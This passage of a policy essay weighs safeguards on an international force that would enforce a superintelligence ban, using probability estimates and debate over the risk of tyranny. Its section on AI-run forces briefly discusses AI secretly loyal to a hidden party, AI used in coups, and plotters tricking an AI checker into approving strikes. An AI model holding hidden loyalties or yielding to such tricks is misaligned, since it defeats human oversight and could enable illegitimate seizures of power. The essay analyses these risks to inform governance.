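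Morgenthau drew on the history of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of hundreds of mostly German states that had trouble meeting either test. In 1756 Frederick the Great of Prussia invaded Saxony, and in January 1757 the Empire's assembly voted to raise an army against him. Many of the Protestant soldiers sent by smaller states sympathised with Frederick. That November about 22,000 Prussians routed this army and its French allies at Rossbach, a combined force nearly twice their size.

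A city's police are usually effective because most residents obey the law and will help catch a burglar. Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist, doubted that this is true of states. In *Erewhon or Lilliput?* (1963), he cited Inis Claude's observation that even a world government would face a rebellious group much as a national government faces a minority, not as police face a lone offender. If the force bombs a secret laboratory, it may face a whole population that resents it. Harold Urey had the same worry in 1945 about bombing secret factories in the United States.

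Hoffmann also compared law to a plate glass window. Breaking the window makes a noise and brings the police, while a stone thrown across an open field attracts less attention. He thought this was an advantage of informal restraints, because violating them was less likely to cause a crisis. For a strike force, though, it might be better if violations did attract attention. Countries that need to act together against a dishonest council must first notice that it has broken a rule, and a published list of forbidden targets would make that easier.

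Policing a single offence may not require a worldwide political community. Governments that agree on little else have cooperated against pirates, and they might cooperate against people building superintelligence if they came to see the danger in the same way. Their soldiers could then share a conception of justice wide enough to cover the mandate.

But the force could be used for much more than the ban its members agree on. Soldiers from India and Pakistan might both believe in the ban, yet disagree completely about which side in Kashmir deserves to keep its air bases. According to *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force*, Schelling thought any serious international force would need a strategy, and that choosing one would become a central issue in world politics. A government that influenced the strategy would influence much more than the enforcement of one ban.

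### If AI runs the force

Much of the case for governing armed forces assumes they consist of people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators have always needed others to fight and work for them. If AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, a few people could seize power without persuading anyone. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state, or their developer might have trained them to be secretly loyal to someone else.

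In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the person they work for tells them to. They are especially worried about governments using agents that will obey any order, which they call AI henchmen.

If this proposal were applied to a strike force, an AI system planning an attack could read the inspectors' report, compare it with the treaty and refuse to continue if the target was a palace. Designers might therefore build a purpose into the AI system, which they can't do with a penetrator because it explodes wherever its coordinates send it.

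Whether this is safer than a human crew depends partly on how alike the operators are. Suppose an improper strike needs twenty people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88%. If twenty copies of one AI system with the same 10% chance replace them, and all the copies reach the same decision, the chance falls to 10%. Better training might raise it to 99%, higher than for the human crew, but a software update could undo that improvement, as with a drone trained to recognise forbidden targets.

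The system would also have to learn the law from somebody. Lawyers and courts gradually widened America's 2001 authorisation of military force to cover groups that the text did not mention, and an AI system trained to follow the law would probably have accepted the wider reading. Such a system would guard much better against a rebellious general than against a council whose lawyers stretch the treaty. Designers could instead train it to keep to a narrow reading of the treaty whatever the council says, but it would then have a veto over the council, and the council would want the power to retrain it.

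This idea is particularly difficult for supporters of a superintelligence ban. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can adjust an AI system's internal settings to give it a chosen goal, that its workings are largely opaque, and that users can fairly easily trick current models into producing forbidden outputs. People who believe this should hesitate to let an AI system guard the bombers. They could reply that checking one target against one treaty is much easier than making a superintelligence safe, and that the ban would keep the permitted systems fairly weak. That seems right, but a commander planning a coup would have a strong motive to find a way to trick the system.

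AI would be safer as an extra check than as a replacement for the crew. Suppose a human crew would let through half of all improper orders and an AI checker would let through a fifth. If both must approve an order, and they err independently, a tenth of improper orders get through. They would not err independently if both received the same forged intelligence report.

### Do the four limits cover for one another?

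No single limit deals with every danger, but several together might. The table compares each limit against three ways the force could go wrong.

| Limit | Capture by commanders | Misuse by lawful controllers | Failure to act when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few weapons | Reduces what they can seize | Does little against threats | More likely once stocks run low |
| Scattered bases | Less to seize at each base, but more bases to guard | No help | Less likely, because the force can survive an attack |
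| Several parties' consent | Helps if locks enforce it | Helps while the parties want different things | More likely |
| Reliance on member states | Leaves little at the centre to seize | Restrains the council more than its largest members | More likely if a large contributor refuses |

The limits complement one another best in guarding against capture. A cap on weapons offsets some of the extra risk from having more bases, and locks make each captured weapon less useful.

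All four limits can fail to prevent misuse if the United States and China agree on an improper strike. The two countries may be able to deliver the necessary votes, provide the aircraft, press other countries for bases and approve new bombs afterwards.

Suppose each of the four limits has a 20% chance of failing to stop a particular abuse, and the abuse goes ahead only if all four fail. If they fail independently, the abuse succeeds about once in 600 attempts. If there is also a 5% chance that the great powers collude and defeat all four at once, it succeeds about once in 19 attempts. Adding a fifth limit that depends on the same great powers would make almost no difference.

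Some of the limits also conflict with the purpose of the force. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* considers letting states keep the factories and other facilities that a world force would need. It rejects the idea because a state could then cripple the force by withholding supplies, and the force is meant to be one that no state can challenge. A force that relies on member states for supplies therefore could not act against the strongest of them.

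### One design, three tests

Under a design that uses all four limits, an international body might own 28 penetrators and keep seven at each of four bases, in countries without a bomber that can carry them. Member states would own the bombers, tankers and escorts. The penetrators would stay locked unless three of five council members, including the United States and China, approved a strike on a named site. A separate body would control the factory. The crew and an AI checker would both see the evidence, and either could refuse. The arrangement would lapse every two years unless its members renewed it.

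Commanders would find this force hard to capture. Mutineers at a base would get seven locked bombs but no aircraft to drop them. A mutinous bomber wing would have aircraft and ordinary bombs, but that danger existed before the treaty. A plot to use the penetrators would need both groups and a way round the locks. If each of the four bases and the bomber wing had an independent 1% chance of mutiny in a given year, a base and the wing would both mutiny in the same year about once in 2,500 years. One political crisis could set off both, so the real risk is higher, but the design is still much safer than a single army with everything at one airfield.

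The risk of misuse by lawful controllers depends on whether the two great powers want the same thing. In the earlier example, each council member independently approves an unjustified strike with probability 0.2. The United States and China would both approve 4% of these strikes, and at least one of the other three members would approve 49%. If the crew and the AI checker let through 10% of improper orders, about 0.2% of unjustified strikes would go ahead. That figure would rise to 4.9% if the United States and China had made a deal to support the strike, and to 49% if they had also forged evidence good enough to convince the crew and the checker.

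The council could give one required key to judges chosen by countries without nuclear weapons. The judges could then block a strike that the great powers had agreed on among themselves, as long as the judges had their own sources of intelligence. This arrangement would still not stop the United States from using its own bombers without the council.

The safeguards also make justified strikes less likely to succeed. If the United States and China each approve a justified strike with probability 0.9, and at least one of the other three members is almost certain to agree, the council approves it about 81% of the time. Suppose the crew and the AI checker each let 95% of justified strikes proceed, and a strike that goes ahead destroys the site 80% of the time. The chance of destroying the site is then 58%.

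The safeguards would lower the chance that an owner loses a secret site from 80% to 58%. If the site costs 4 to build, an 80% chance of losing it deters any owner who values the project at less than 20, while a 58% chance deters only those who value it at less than about 10. An owner who values it at 50 would go ahead either way. The safeguards would therefore weaken deterrence mainly against moderately determined violators, since the force could not deter the most determined ones anyway.

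The design also could not act against the United States or China, where the leading AI developers are. Hamilton would probably have seen this as the absurdity he warned about, since the council would be responsible for a worldwide ban without the means to enforce it everywhere. The alternative is to remove the safeguards and build a force able to defeat both countries, but then no one outside it could resist its misuse.

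### How much risk of tyranny is acceptable?

People who agree on all of this may still disagree about whether to build the force, because they have very different estimates of the dangers of building it and of not building it.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause partly because the global government needed to enforce one could lead to permanent tyranny. In a comment on 21 September 2023, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if efforts to enforce a global pause worked, but did not expect them to work. Belrose put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI at only 1–2% in the same comment.

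David Manheim, who supported international regulation, objected that Belrose had not said what "the efforts" were, since a new body with military powers is very different from an ordinary treaty with inspections. He also pointed out that the world had mostly contained nuclear weapons without a totalitarian world government. Belrose answered that the estimate allowed for an ordinary treaty, but that enforcement would very likely need global governance. The 30–40% estimate therefore covers the risk from surveillance and everything else such a government might do, not just the risk from a strike force.

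The MIRI researchers concede that their plan carries some authoritarian risk but give no comparable figure. They think the present course is riskier, partly because governments could use advanced AI for surveillance, propaganda and repression. They also believe that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and their own estimate is far higher.

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends heavily on these numbers. Suppose it replaces a chance *c* of extinction with a chance *t* of tyranny, and tyranny is a fraction *s* as bad as extinction. The halt is worthwhile if *c* is greater than *st*. With *t* at 35% and *c* at 2%, as Belrose might have it, *s* must be below about 6%. With *c* at 10%, *s* must be below 29%, and many people who think permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction would still reject the halt. With *c* at 90%, the halt is worthwhile even if tyranny is just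 as bad as extinction.

This assumes there is no risk of tyranny without a halt, which MIRI denies. If the chance of tyranny were 20% without a halt and 35% with one, the halt would add only 15 percentage points. With *c* at 10%, *s* could then be as high as 67%.

The length of the ban also matters, because MIRI expects it might have to last for decades. A 30–40% chance of tyranny over fifty years is equivalent to a 0.7–1% chance each year. Good safeguards might reduce a yearly risk of 1% to 0.1%, which would cut the fifty-year risk from about 40% to 5%. But nobody has run an institution like this, so there is no track record to show which yearly risk is closer to the truth, and several decades without tyranny would be compatible with either.
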